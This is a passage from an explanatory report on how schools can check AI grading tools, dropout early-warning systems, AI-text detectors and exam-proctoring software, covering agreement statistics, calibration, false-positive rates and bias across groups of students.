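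| Students wrongly passed | 5 | 10 |

Exact agreement and kappa are the same for both machines, although the generous one passes ten of the 25 students who should fail. The mean difference shows that it marks too high, but is zero for the other machine, whose 20 wrong marks cancel out. Counting errors at the pass mark would catch ten of those 20 but miss the other ten, which are between marks of 1 and 2 and don't affect who passes.

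*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* compared the marks of language models from 2024 and 2025 with the average of two assessors' marks, on a scale of 0 to 27. The trial exams comprised 781 essays from year 9 and 764 from year 12. On the year 9 essays, OpenAI's o4-mini had no average bias, but its marks were still off by an average of 2.68 points. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro marked the same essays an average of 3.66 points too low. GPT-4.1's marks were on average 1.71 points too high in year 9 and 4.68 points too high in year 12, so a correction based on year 9 would have left the year 12 marks about three points too high.

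The Estonian study also counted how often a model's total fell within the range of the human marks. o4-mini's total did so for 68% of the year 9 essays, and GPT-4.1's did so for 36% of the year 12 essays. But the range is generous, because it runs from the sum of the lower marks in each of nine categories to the sum of the higher ones. If two assessors differ by one point in eight categories, four in each direction, the range is eight points wide even though their totals are identical.

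Correlation also fails to detect bias. If a tool marks every paper three points higher than the teacher does, its marks still correlate perfectly with the teacher's. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, AlGhamdi (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 grade handwritten midterm exams from a university computer graphics course in Saudi Arabia. On 20 papers, the model's marks had a correlation of 0.97 with the human marks. They differed from the human marks by an average of 0.85 out of 20 and were on average 0.68 too high, so most of the error was in the students' favour. An error of that size could move a student across a grade boundary. AlGhamdi concludes that the system cannot yet replace the instructor's judgement in boundary cases or on questions that require drawing, where it did worst. The study doesn't show how closely the model would agree with another lecturer,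 because AlGhamdi taught the course and was the only human marker.

Automated marking can also wrongly fail students. AlGhamdi cites a study by Kortemeyer, Nöhl and Onishchuk in which GPT-4 marked 252 thermodynamics exams. About 95% of the students it identified as passing had passed, but it identified only about half of all the students who passed. A university could therefore have trusted its passes much more than its fails.

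### Thresholds in use

The most widely used thresholds go back to Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*. All three worked at Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American testing organisation. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, also from ETS, list them as follows:

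- The kappa or correlation between machine and human marks is at least 0.70.
- The kappa between machine and human is less than 0.10 below the kappa between two humans.
- The average machine and human marks differ by less than 0.15 standard deviations.

The 0.70 figure is based on the idea that the machine should account for about half of the variation in marks, since 0.7² is 0.49. Both machines pass this test in the 100-essay example. The generous machine fails the test of average marks because the human marks have a standard deviation of 0.71, so its extra 0.2 points amount to 0.28 standard deviations.

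*Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) still treats a kappa above 0.70 as acceptable for live scoring and one above 0.80 as strong. Texas evaluates its scoring engine on exact agreement, kappa and the standardised difference between average marks, and reports that every reading and writing question in spring 2024 met its criteria.

The thresholds cover only part of what a school should check. Williamson and colleagues also asked for evidence that the scoring suits the purpose of the test, that scores relate sensibly to other measures of the same ability, that results hold across tasks, and that the consequences for groups of students are acceptable. They wrote their specific guidelines for automated scores used alongside human ones in high-stakes tests, so a school that lets a tool mark alone is going beyond that use.

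What counts as a good kappa also depends on how reliable the human marks are. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) derives the highest kappa a perfect machine could reach when the human marks contain errors, and shows that the kappa between two humans can underestimate it. The reason is easier to see with correlations. Suppose two equally reliable teachers make independent random errors, and their marks correlate at 0.64. A machine that always found the true mark would correlate with either teacher at √0.64, or 0.80, because only the teacher's marks would contain errors. A tool that correlated with each teacher at 0.70 would therefore agree with them better than they agree with each other, but still be well short of the 0.80 that a perfect machine would reach.

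Casabianca and colleagues explored a measure that allows for such errors, the proportional reduction in mean-squared error. It shows how well the machine predicts the average mark that many human raters would give an essay, compared with simply giving every essay the overall average mark. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than giving every essay the average. They had seen one test question with a kappa of 0.86 and almost no difference in average marks, but a value of only 0.25 on this measure. The usual thresholds would have approved the machine for that question. The measure requires some essays with at least two human marks, and it has no accepted pass level yet.

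Claims that a machine beats human markers need checking, because the result can depend on how the two are compared. In the computer vision exam, the marks from the best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, differed from the mean of two human graders' marks by an average of 1.64 points out of 35, while the graders differed from each other by 2.61. The mean contains less error than either grader's marks alone, so Habibullah and colleagues also tested the model as if it were a third grader. Of the six setups that had matched or beaten the human figure, three were still better than a human grader in this stricter test and three were about level.

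### How many essays are enough?

As a rule of thumb, if a random sample of *n* essays contains no serious error, the true rate of serious errors is unlikely to be above 3/*n*. That limit is about 5% for 60 essays, 2% for the 150 in the earlier example, and 1% for 300. AlGhamdi's comparison used 20 papers, so even if none had contained a serious error, it could not have ruled out a rate of 14%.

Mikhelson's platform unlocks automatic grading of the whole class when the instructor disagrees with at most one of the 15 scores. A grader with a 28% disagreement rate would pass this check about once in 20 attempts, and one with a 20% rate about once in six. After a failed check, the platform uses the disputed scores as examples and tries again with new scores. If the examples don't improve the grader, one with a 20% disagreement rate has about an even chance of passing within four attempts. Instructors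 can still override any score after a successful check, but they may be less inclined to do so.

Estimating the average difference between the tool's marks and the teachers' takes fewer essays than showing that serious errors are rare. If the differences have a standard deviation of two points, a sample of 150 essays is enough to estimate the average to within about 0.3 points, but it is too small to show that serious errors affect fewer than 1% of students.

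A school with only 90 history essays a year can have teachers mark all of them twice. The school then knows how the tool did on those essays, but not how the tool will do next year. It can add next year's essays to the sample if neither the tool nor the type of task has changed. It can also pool results with other schools that set the same task, but it should check whether the tool does equally well in each school.

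### What a change of prompt can do

The results of a sample apply only to the configuration that produced the marks. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) notes that two configurations of the same scoring software can give the same response different scores. With a language model, the configuration includes the prompt, which a teacher may be able to edit.

Habibullah and colleagues tested a change to the prompt that an instructor might make. In the default prompt, they told the model to be "a strict but fair teaching assistant" and supplied the question, a rubric, a reference solution and guidelines. In the altered version, they described the model as harsh and told it to give any incomplete or faulty task the lowest score it could defend, with the instruction "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly."

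On the computer vision exam, this change pushed 14 of the 17 open-weight models to an average error of at least 8 points out of 35. Three of them practically stopped awarding marks. The tone was not the cause, since one of those three models still gave almost everyone zero when the researchers changed "harsh" to "fair" and kept the other two sentences. The sentence about partial credit alone made two out of three models stop grading. It contradicted the marking scheme in the same prompt, which awarded partial credit, but the researchers could not establish that this conflict was the cause.

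The leading commercial models marked more harshly after the edit, but their marking did not break down. The average error rose from 1.86 to 2.75 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 2.43 to 4.43 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and from 3.54 to 5.17 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.5's error went from below the gap between two human graders to far above it.

On the machine learning exam, the same edit made ten of the 17 open-weight models worse and seven better. With the default prompt, most models had marked this exam too generously, so the harsher instructions cancelled some of the bias. A school that tried the edit only on this exam might have adopted it as an improvement. In Estonia, a milder instruction not to be lenient barely changed GPT-4.1's marks for year 12, which went from 4.68 to 4.27 points too high. A school can't predict how a new sentence in the prompt will affect marks, so it has to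 measure the effect.

The researchers read the rationales for the marks in two of the runs with many zeros. In one run, 20% of the zeros came with a rationale that listed partial credit, and in the other, 43% did. A teacher could have spotted these errors by comparing the rationale with the mark, but most of the zeros had no such contradiction.

Fine-tuning, or further training on marked examples, largely removed the problem. The researchers trained five small models on about 3,900 graded answers from the two exams. All five then agreed with the human graders at least as well as another grader would have, and harsh instructions changed their average error by no more than 0.32 points. Few schools could do this themselves, but a supplier could. A school can at least stop teachers from editing the prompt, store it with the audit results, and mark the sample again whenever the prompt changes.

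### Earlier essays in the model's context

A language model's context is all the text it receives with a request. If a teacher pastes essays one after another into the same chat, the context for the tenth essay includes the first nine and their marks.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, tested the effect on reading reports from a graduate course in software engineering. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast marked 50 reports under three conditions: each report in isolation, all reports in alphabetical order with the earlier ones left in the context, and the same in reverse order. The researchers ran each condition three times and averaged the marks.

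With either order, the marks differed from those given in isolation by more than chance would explain (*p* < 0.001). The ranking of students changed too. On a measure where 1 means students' relative standing is the same, the alphabetical and isolated marks scored 0.374, while repeated runs in isolation, on the full set of 180 reports, scored at least 0.67.

It is less clear that the earlier reports made the marks worse. The researchers counted how many of the reports that teaching assistants had graded B or below fell in the bottom fifth of the model's marks. The share was 41.67% when the model marked each report in isolation, 33.33% when it marked them in alphabetical order and 25% in reverse order. These percentages match 5, 4 and 3 reports out of 12, so the gaps could easily be chance. Only one assistant graded each report, so the study can't show how much two people would have differed.

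A teacher could not have judged the reliability of Grok's marks from the quality of its feedback. The researchers spot-checked its comments from the isolated runs on all 180 reports and found no factual errors. Yet the 40% of reports that Grok ranked lowest included only 48% to 55% of those with low human grades, compared with about 40% for a random ranking.

A school can test whether an essay's position in a batch affects its mark by submitting the same ten essays alone, at the start of a batch and at the end. If position affects the marks, the supplier should start a new session for every essay. Teachers who use a general chatbot should also start a new session for each essay.

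A model can mark consistently and still be wrong. When Claude Opus 4.6 regraded 15 of the handwritten exams a week later, its marks were very similar (0.96 on the same kind of scale), but they would also have been similar if it had repeated its own mistakes. AlGhamdi cites a comparison of five language models in which consistency was unrelated to accuracy, as measured against human graders.

### Whether the marks measure the right thing

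Agreement with both teachers doesn't show that the tool is measuring quality of argument. In the original 100-essay table, which has five errors in each of four cells, the 20 wrong marks could be random slips. The tool could also be giving higher marks to longer essays, so that it marks ten short, well-argued essays too low and ten long, empty ones too high. Both explanations would produce the same table and the same kappa of 0.80.

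Barkaoui and Woodworth point out that automated scoring systems may use different criteria from human raters or weight the same criteria differently. In the handwritten exams, for example, Claude repeatedly gave credit for the right keywords in answers that showed little understanding, despite a correlation of 0.97. AlGhamdi also cites a study in which ChatGPT 3.5 accepted answers to a related but different question, a mistake the human experts did not make.

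The choice of tasks can make agreement between automated and human marks look more meaningful than it is. In 2012, the education researcher Mark Shermis presented a widely publicised paper claiming that machines graded essays as well as expert human raters. Perelman objected that more than half of the responses were essentially single paragraphs. Matching human scores on single paragraphs doesn't show that a machine can follow an argument over three pages.

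Besides checking how closely the tool's marks agree with teachers' marks, a school can compare both with a separate measure of the same ability, such as a supervised essay later in the year. If the teachers' marks predict the later result clearly better than the tool's, the tool is probably missing something that the teachers notice.

The school can also alter essays and check whether the automated marks change as they should. Shuffling the paragraphs or replacing relevant evidence with true but irrelevant facts should lower the mark for argument. Adding empty sentences should not raise it. Teachers should also mark the altered essays, without knowing which have been altered, to check that the changes affect human marks as expected.

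### Sending uncertain cases to people

Some scoring systems estimate how likely each mark is to be right and refer the least certain cases to a person. In Texas, which uses this arrangement, the engine scored almost 9.7 million written answers in reading and writing tests in spring 2024. People then scored 28.2% of them, and their scores replaced the engine's. These included a random sample of about 10%, answers with unusual features, and answers in the lowest tenth for confidence.

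The Texas Education Agency found that the engine performed poorly on the low-confidence answers, and took this as a sign that the system was referring the right answers to human markers. But a school also needs to know how many errors remain among the answers that the system does not refer.

Suppose the history tool makes 50 serious errors in 1,000 essays and refers the 100 essays it is least confident about to teachers. If its confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, about five of the errors would be in those 100 essays. If teachers find 30, the referral is useful, since it catches 60% of the errors for 10% of the reading. But 20 errors remain in the other 900 essays, a rate of 2.2%. To estimate that rate, the school needs a random sample of the essays that the tool did not refer, marked blind as before. The 3/*n* rule applies to this sample too. The most useful essays to read are those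 that the tool marked confidently but wrongly, because no one would otherwise have checked them.

Referring more essays to human markers leaves fewer errors but saves less work. AlGhamdi describes a study by Kortemeyer, Caspar and Horica of a year-long calculus course, in which GPT-5 marked the exams of 342 students. Without a filter, the model's marks explained 85% of the variation in the human marks. With a cautious confidence filter, they explained 95%, but people had to mark about 70% of the items. A school should choose its cut-off for referral on one set of essays and test it on another, because the cut-off will look better than it really is if it is tested on the essays used to choose it.

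Some essays may never be referred to a human scorer. In Texas, an essay of fewer than nine words automatically got a zero and did not go to a human scorer. A school should find out which such rules its tool applies and draw a separate sample of the zeros for a teacher to check, which takes seconds when the essays are that short.

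## Checking predictions of failure and accusations of cheating

The overall accuracy of a warning system or cheating detector doesn't show how many of the students it flags are flagged wrongly.

### Sensitivity, precision and false-positive rate

Kieser and colleagues give these full results for their hypothetical warning system, which predicts who will fail a physics exam:

| | Failed the exam | Passed the exam | Total |
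|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| **Not flagged** | 20 | 900 | 920 |
| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The system's accuracy is 93%, but one that predicted a pass for everyone would be right about 95% of the students without finding anyone who needs help. Three other measures are more useful:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of true cases that a system flags. Here it is 30 of the 50 students who fail, or 60%.
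- **Precision** is the share of flags that are true. Of the 80 flagged students, 30 fail, or 37.5%.
- **False-positive rate** is the share of people without the condition whom the system flags anyway. Here it is 50 of the 950 students who pass, or 5.3%.

Most of the flags are wrong, because 19 times as many students pass as fail. The supplier could still truthfully advertise a false-positive rate of about 5%, which a teacher might take to mean that 95% of the flags are right.

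Warning systems typically compute each student's risk of failing and flag students whose risk is above a cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more of the students who will fail but also produces more false flags. Kieser and colleagues consider missed students the most harmful error, which makes sense if a flag leads to an offer of tutoring that students can decline. If a flag moves students to an easier course, false flags do harm too. A school should therefore decide what will happen to flagged students before it chooses the cut-off.

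### Calibration and testing on a later year

A system is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. For example, about 30% of the students it gives a 30% risk of failing should fail. To check this, a school groups students by predicted risk and counts the failures in each group. In a group of 40 students with a 30% risk, it should expect 12 failures, but anything from 6 to 18 could easily be due to chance, so most schools will need to pool data from several years or several schools.

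Calibration matters to a teacher deciding about one student, because the system may flag one student at a 35% risk of failing and another at 90%. Kieser and colleagues want systems to report how uncertain each prediction is, so that teachers look more closely at students whose predicted pass is very uncertain. That only helps if the reported probabilities are accurate. Even then, a 30% risk describes a group of students with similar data, and the teacher may know something that sets this student apart.

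Good calibration isn't enough, because a system that gave each of these 1,000 students a 5% risk would be perfectly calibrated on them but could not tell any of them apart.

The school should run these checks on students from a later year than those whose records the supplier used to build the system. Students from the same year whose records the supplier set aside for testing took the same exam and had the same teachers, so testing on them can't show how well the system works with a new exam or with teachers who set more work online. The inputs must also date from before the warning. If a supplier tests a November warning with attendance figures for the whole year, the warning will look more accurate than it could be in November.

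### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin's education department ran its Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). It predicted whether middle-school students would graduate from high school on time. The Markup (2023), an investigative technology news outlet, reported that schools received a list twice a year with a green, yellow or red label beside each student's name.

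In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), Perdomo, Britton and colleagues evaluated the system on about 215,000 students who had received scores in eighth grade and whose later outcomes were known. The models combined many decision trees and were not deep networks. They used more than 40 facts about each student, including test scores, family income, race and school size. The department trained new models every year on the five most recent year groups with known outcomes.

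| Label | Share of students | Graduated on time |
|---|---|---|
| High risk (red) | about 11% | under 70% |
| Moderate risk (yellow) | about 6% | 83% |
| Low risk (green) | about 83% | nearly 97% |

The labels separated students into groups with clearly different prospects. Still, more than two-thirds of the students with a red label graduated on time, although some may have done so because they received help because of the label. The green group was so large that it contained roughly a third of the students who did not graduate on time, based on these rounded figures.

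Given one student who graduated on time and one who didn't, the system ranked the pair correctly about 80% of the time. An early estimate from 2015 was 86%, so a district that relied on it would have expected the system to be more accurate than it was.

The scores were poorly calibrated and understated students' chances of graduating. Perdomo and colleagues consider this harmless overall, because schools used the scores to rank students and the ranking was sound. But it distorted comparisons between White and non-White students. White students whose actual graduation rate was 80% had scores of around 35%, while non-White students with the same rate had scores closer to 60%. A school that helped the lowest-scoring students first would have reached White students before non-White students who were equally likely to drop out.

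### Did the warnings help?

Perdomo and colleagues compared students with scores just below and just above the cut-off for a red label to estimate the label's effect. These students were nearly identical apart from the label, so it would probably be the cause of any jump in graduation rates at the cut-off. Among 1,888 students near the cut-off, a red label instead of a yellow one raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2.0 to 11.6, so the true effect could be zero or quite large. For a yellow label instead of a green one, the estimate was 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1. The method gives no estimate for students far below the cut-off, who may need help most.

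Schools may not have known what to do with the labels. The state offered training, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes that the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores. The state also did not systematically record what schools did for flagged students.

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether the state needed individual scores. They trained two new models on the same students. One used only facts about schools and districts, such as average test scores and local income, and the other also used each student's own record. They tested both on about 40,000 students whose records they had not used for training. Of the 11% whom the fuller model ranked as most at risk, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% for the school-level model. Each model picked out about 4,400 students, so the fuller one identified roughly 300 more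 who did not graduate on time.

The researchers argue that this difference doesn't matter. If tutoring raises a student's chance of graduating by five percentage points, it will add the same number of graduates in either group. School-level predictions also need less data and point to remedies such as smaller classes. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup that school-level predictions offer a more practical way to improve graduation rates.

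The argument assumes that help works equally well for any student who isn't already very likely to graduate. The Wisconsin data can't confirm this, because the estimated effects come only from students near the cut-offs. School-level predictions also miss struggling students in successful schools. About 10% of the test students were outside the school-level model's high-risk group even though the individual model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. A counsellor who has to choose 20 students from one school can't use a score that is the same for everyone there.

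The result also depends on how segregated Wisconsin's districts are, and Perdomo and colleagues caution against applying it to places such as New York City. Before it pays for individual scores, a district elsewhere can repeat the comparison by checking how many more students the scores identify than a ranking of schools does.

### What advisers know that the algorithm does not

Georgia State University kept the kind of records that Wisconsin lacked. In a randomised trial of students who entered in 2016, 520 received intensive advising, which combined an early-warning system with regular reviews of their degree plans, and 517 received the usual advising. After six years, the graduation rate was seven percentage points higher among the students assigned to intensive advising.

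The trial tested the whole programme, so the gain can't be credited to the algorithm. The advisers on the programme had about 150 students each, half the university's usual number. None of the other ten institutions in the trial saw a significant benefit, and many of them struggled to keep enough advisers.

*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) studied the advisers' notes. One student had a health condition that made walking difficult and needed classes close together. Another was staying with friends and family because their mother was looking for somewhere to live. A third had missed an appointment while sorting out a refund that had gone to the wrong bank. A model that works from grades, test scores and family finances is unlikely to have this information.

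Advisers also used what they learned to respond differently to similar requests. One student felt uncomfortable in a maths course and wanted to take it in the summer instead. The adviser agreed to a withdrawal because the student had already managed two summer classes. Another student wanted a "break" from maths but needed more credits, so the adviser urged them to take the course.

To look for such judgement in the data, the researchers paired students who were nearly identical in the university's administrative records and tested whether the advisers' actions still predicted grades or enrolment. Five of the 20 types of action did, and these made up 67% of all the actions logged. Schechtman and colleagues therefore estimate that two-thirds of the actions were potentially "expertly targeted", meaning that advisers used information the algorithm lacked to choose an action that helped.

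"Potentially" matters here, because an action can pass this test without helping anyone. Students who ask for help with next term's timetable probably already plan to return, so timetable advice would predict enrolment even if it had no effect. The researchers also had no access to the risk scores or the details of the model, so they could not count how often an adviser rightly ignored a flag or helped a student whom the system had missed. A school that introduces a warning system should store each score alongside what staff did and why, so that it can count such cases later.

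### How common cheating is affects what a flag means

False positives matter much more in detecting cheating than in predicting failure, because a student wrongly flagged for cheating may face a misconduct hearing, while one wrongly predicted to fail may get tutoring they don't need.

Suppose a detector flags 90% of machine-written essays and 2% of human-written ones. Its precision depends on how many of the essays are machine-written:

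| Machine-written essays per 1,000 | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | about 20 | 31% |
| 50 | 45 | 19 | 70% |
| 300 | 270 | 14 | 95% |

A panel that sees only the flag can't tell which row applies. The rate could be low in a course where students write most of their drafts in class, and much higher elsewhere. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran essays from applicants to an American master's programme in public policy through the detector GPTZero. In 2025, it classified 29% of them as AI-written with high confidence, although the programme prohibited AI use.

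In every row, an honest student has a 2% risk of being flagged per essay. Over ten essays, the risk of being flagged at least once is about 18% if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a detector that wrongly flags one essay because of a student's style is likely to do so again. In that case, fewer honest students get flagged, but some get flagged repeatedly.

Vanderbilt University turned off Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023. It pointed out that it had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin the year before, so even the company's claimed 1% false-positive rate would have meant about 750 wrongly flagged papers.

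### Measured error rates of AI-text detectors

Researchers can measure false positives without knowing who cheated, by testing detectors on text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Isley and colleagues did this with application essays from 2020 to 2022. The table shows the share of applicants in each year with at least one wrongly flagged essay:

| What counts as a flag | GPTZero | Pangram |
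|---|---|---|
| "AI" label (for GPTZero, with high confidence) | 0.5% to 1.4% | 0.2% to 0.5% |
| "AI" or "mixed" label, at any confidence | 4.7% to 6.8% | 6.3% to 11.9% |

GPTZero confidently labeled only 0.1% to 0.3% of essays as "AI", but each applicant submitted at least five, so the share of applicants with a flagged essay could be higher. A university that treats "mixed" labels as evidence of cheating would wrongly suspect many more people.

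Text that isn't part of the student's essay can also affect the result. Before their analysis, the researchers removed headers, essay questions and formatting left over from file conversion. This changed the label of 1,015 essays (2.7%), 865 of which had been labelled AI. Staff should make sure that a detector receives only the essay itself.

Epoch AI, a research institute, tested versions of three detectors that were available in June 2026 on 495 passages that 99 published authors wrote before 2022. GPTZero and Pangram flagged none as AI-written, and Originality.ai flagged 19, or 4%, of which 16 were fiction. For GPTZero and Pangram, the rule of thumb for samples with no errors gives a true rate of false flags below about 0.6%, but the real limit is somewhat higher because the sample included five passages by each author. Of 297 passages that a language model had written from a simple prompt,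 Pangram missed none, Originality.ai one and GPTZero two.

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested the same three products on 1,992 human-written passages. All three had false-positive rates of 1% or less on news, blogs, novels and CVs. On product reviews, which averaged about 80 words, the rate reached 2.4% for GPTZero. An open-source detector based on an older language model, RoBERTa, flagged between 31% and 78% of human-written passages, depending on the genre. The researchers set each product's cut-off on the same passages they used to measure its errors, so the rates are probably too favourable. For education, they recommend a strict limit on false positives, even though the detector will then miss more machine-written text.

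These results are much better than those from 2023, but they don't show how well a detector will perform on coursework. Epoch AI tested professional writers' work, and Jabarian and Imas used no student essays. Applicants to a competitive master's programme write differently from 14-year-olds. Essays from before ChatGPT also can't show how detectors treat honest students who have since picked up a chatbot's phrasing. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) cites independent studies that still find substantial numbers of false positives and false negatives.

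None of the three sets of measurements covers Turnitin's detector. Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?* reports that Turnitin declined to make it available for testing and said its false-positive rate was 4% for individual sentences. At that rate, a 50-sentence essay written without AI would have two sentences highlighted on average, so a few highlighted sentences are not evidence of cheating.

### Second-language writers and autistic students

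In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, an English test. The average false-positive rate was 61.3%, according to *Who Wrote This?* (2026). Of the 91 essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. *Who Wrote This?* warns that these figures may not hold for current tools. Isley and colleagues found no evidence that detectors wrongly flagged international applicants, or applicants who had taken an English test, more often than others. Those applicants may have written better English than Liang's test-takers, so a school with many beginners in English should still test its detector on writing those students have done under supervision.

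Less is known about autistic students. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) used a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise text from GPT-2, so its experiment can't provide error rates for current products. Bloomberg reports that Moira Olmsted, an autistic student, received a zero after a detector flagged one of her assignments. Her university changed the grade but warned her that it would treat another flag like plagiarism. If her writing style caused the false flag, it would probably cause another, and the second flag would add little evidence that she had cheated.

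### What a score of 98% means

If a detector reports "98% AI-generated", the number could mean several things. *Who Wrote This?* lists the probability that AI generated the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some point, and the fraction of the text that looks like AI. GPTZero estimates the probabilities that a text is human, AI-written or mixed, while Turnitin reports the share of the text it attributes to AI. None of these is the probability that the student broke a rule.

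*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* points out that a single score doesn't distinguish AI-generated text from text a student wrote with AI's help. A course may allow students to correct grammar with AI but forbid them to generate a draft. According to *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026), most detectors also struggle with essays that a person and an AI wrote together. The paper argues that institutions should agree on how to use detectors rather than leave it to individual instructors. Otherwise, one instructor might report a student for a "mixed" label that a colleague would ignore.

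### Evidence beyond the flag

Detectors often make the same mistakes, so a second detector is not a reliable check on the first. If the seven detectors in Liang's test had made errors independently, they would have unanimously flagged at most about three of the 91 essays. They unanimously flagged 18, all written by humans.

A reader's impression is also weak evidence. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge essays, half of which GPTZero had classified as AI-written. When the officers thought an essay was more likely to be AI-written, their judgment matched GPTZero's classification 68% of the time. Guessing would have matched it about 50% of the time. One officer rated nearly every essay as probably human.

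Evidence about how the student produced the work is more useful:

- **Drafts and version history.** A document that grew over several days, with deletions and rewritten paragraphs, supports the student's account. A long passage that appeared all at once needs an explanation, but the student may have written it in another program.
- **References.** An educator can check whether the cited books and articles exist and whether they support the claims in the essay. Language models sometimes invent sources.
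- **A conversation about the work.** The student can explain why they chose a source or what a paragraph means. Nerves or limited spoken English can make an honest student do badly, so the educator should ask about the content and not judge fluency.
- **Supervised writing.** Earlier work from class shows what the student can do, although students also improve and write differently under time pressure.
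- **The assignment's rules.** The educator should check what help the instructions allowed before asking whether the student used it.

Independent evidence can change the odds considerably. In the example with 10 machine-written essays in 1,000, the detector gives 9 true flags and about 20 false ones, so a flagged essay has about a 31% chance of being machine-written. If invented references appear in 20% of machine-written essays and 1% of human-written ones, the flagged essays would include about 1.8 machine-written and 0.2 human-written ones with invented references. A flagged essay with invented references would then have about a 90% chance of being machine-written. The 20% and 1% figures are made up, and the calculation assumes that human-written essays with invented references are no more likely to trigger the detector than others.

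### How universities and courts have decided

The Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which reviews students' complaints against universities in England and Wales, expects the university to prove misconduct. The usual standard is the balance of probabilities, which means the student is more likely than not to have committed the misconduct. A flag with a precision of 31% doesn't meet this standard. A flag with a precision of 70% would seem to meet it, but if a university relied on such flags alone, three in ten of the students it punished would be innocent.

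The Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 alleged cases of misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, and dismissed about a quarter, according to a 2025 report by the broadcaster ABC. The university said it dismissed any case in which Turnitin's AI report was the only evidence. It stopped using the detector in March 2025.

In *Harris v. Adams* (2024), a federal case in Massachusetts, the school had more evidence. After Turnitin flagged a history project by a student at Hingham High School, the teacher checked the document's revision history and found that the student had spent about 52 minutes in it, while most classmates had spent seven to nine hours. The project also cited books that did not exist. The school punished the student, and his parents sued, arguing among other things that the student handbook did not prohibit AI. The judge found that the school had good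 grounds to conclude that he had cheated, and refused to order it to change his grade while the case continued. The decision did not depend on the detector's accuracy, because the teacher had gathered evidence that anyone could check.

### Exam-monitoring software

Exam-monitoring software records students through their webcams and flags behaviour that looks suspicious, such as looking away from the screen. Researchers can test its sensitivity by asking volunteers to cheat. *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment at the University of Twente in the Netherlands in which Proctorio, a widely used product, monitored 30 computer science students taking a test. The researchers told six of them to cheat and five others to act nervously but answer honestly.

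Proctorio flagged none of the six cheaters, and a person who checked the recordings caught one. With only six cheaters, the true sensitivity could be as high as about 40%, and computer science students may be better than most at avoiding detection. Even so, a university can't take the absence of flags as evidence that an exam was honest.

The software also has to find a face before it can judge where a student is looking. In 2021, the news site Motherboard reported that a student researcher had found that Proctorio used face-detection models from OpenCV, a free software library. When he tested these models on a public set of photographs, they failed to find a face in more than half of the pictures of Black people, a higher failure rate than for any other group. He tested the library's models and not Proctorio itself, which may process images differently.

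*Racial, Skin Tone, and Sex Disparities in Automated Proctoring Software* (Yoder-Himes, Asif and colleagues, 2022) examined the flags that another program gave students in real university courses. The program was significantly more likely to refer Black students and students with darker skin to the instructor for possible cheating. Women with the darkest skin tones were the most likely to be flagged. The researchers did not know for certain who had cheated, so the differences in flags do not directly show differences in false-positive rates. An instructor can reduce the harm by watching the recording before contacting the student, but students with darker skin will still face more scrutiny.

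Robin Pocornie, a Black master's student at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, had to take exams with Proctorio in 2020. The software repeatedly failed to detect her face, so she took her exams with a lamp shining on it. She complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which issues non-binding judgments on discrimination. In December 2022, the Institute found that she had presented enough evidence to presume that the software had discriminated against her, and gave the university an opportunity to prove otherwise.

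In October 2023, after the university had submitted more evidence, the institute concluded that the university's use of the software had not discriminated against Pocornie, but that it had discriminated by handling her complaint carelessly. Pocornie could describe what happened on her own screen, but she could not compare it with what happened to other students because only the university and its supplier had the exam logs.

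## Testing whether groups of students are treated differently

Unlike Pocornie, a school or university can use its records to compare how often a system makes mistakes about different groups of students. It can also run a paired-input test by submitting the same work twice with one detail changed, such as the student's name, and comparing the outputs. Error rates show which groups get wrong results more often, but not why. A paired-input test shows whether a particular detail affects the output, and it works even when nobody knows the right mark. However, it doesn't show how many real students have lost out.

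### Error rates by group

In the earlier example, a teacher and a machine marked 100 essays on a scale from 0 to 2. The machine marked ten essays one point too low and another ten one point too high, and quadratic weighted kappa was 0.80. Suppose English learners wrote 25 of the essays, including all ten that the machine marked too low.

| | English learners | Other students | All students |
|---|---|---|---|
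| Essays | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Marked too low | 10 (40%) | 0 | 10 (10%) |
| Marked too high | 0 | 10 (13%) | 10 (10%) |
| Mean difference (machine minus human) | −0.40 | +0.13 | 0 |

The figures for all students, including kappa, are the same as before, but all five students the machine wrongly fails are English learners.

A school should compare the machine's errors across groups of students, rather than each group's average mark. English learners may get lower marks from the machine because their essays are weaker, in which case teachers will mark them lower too.

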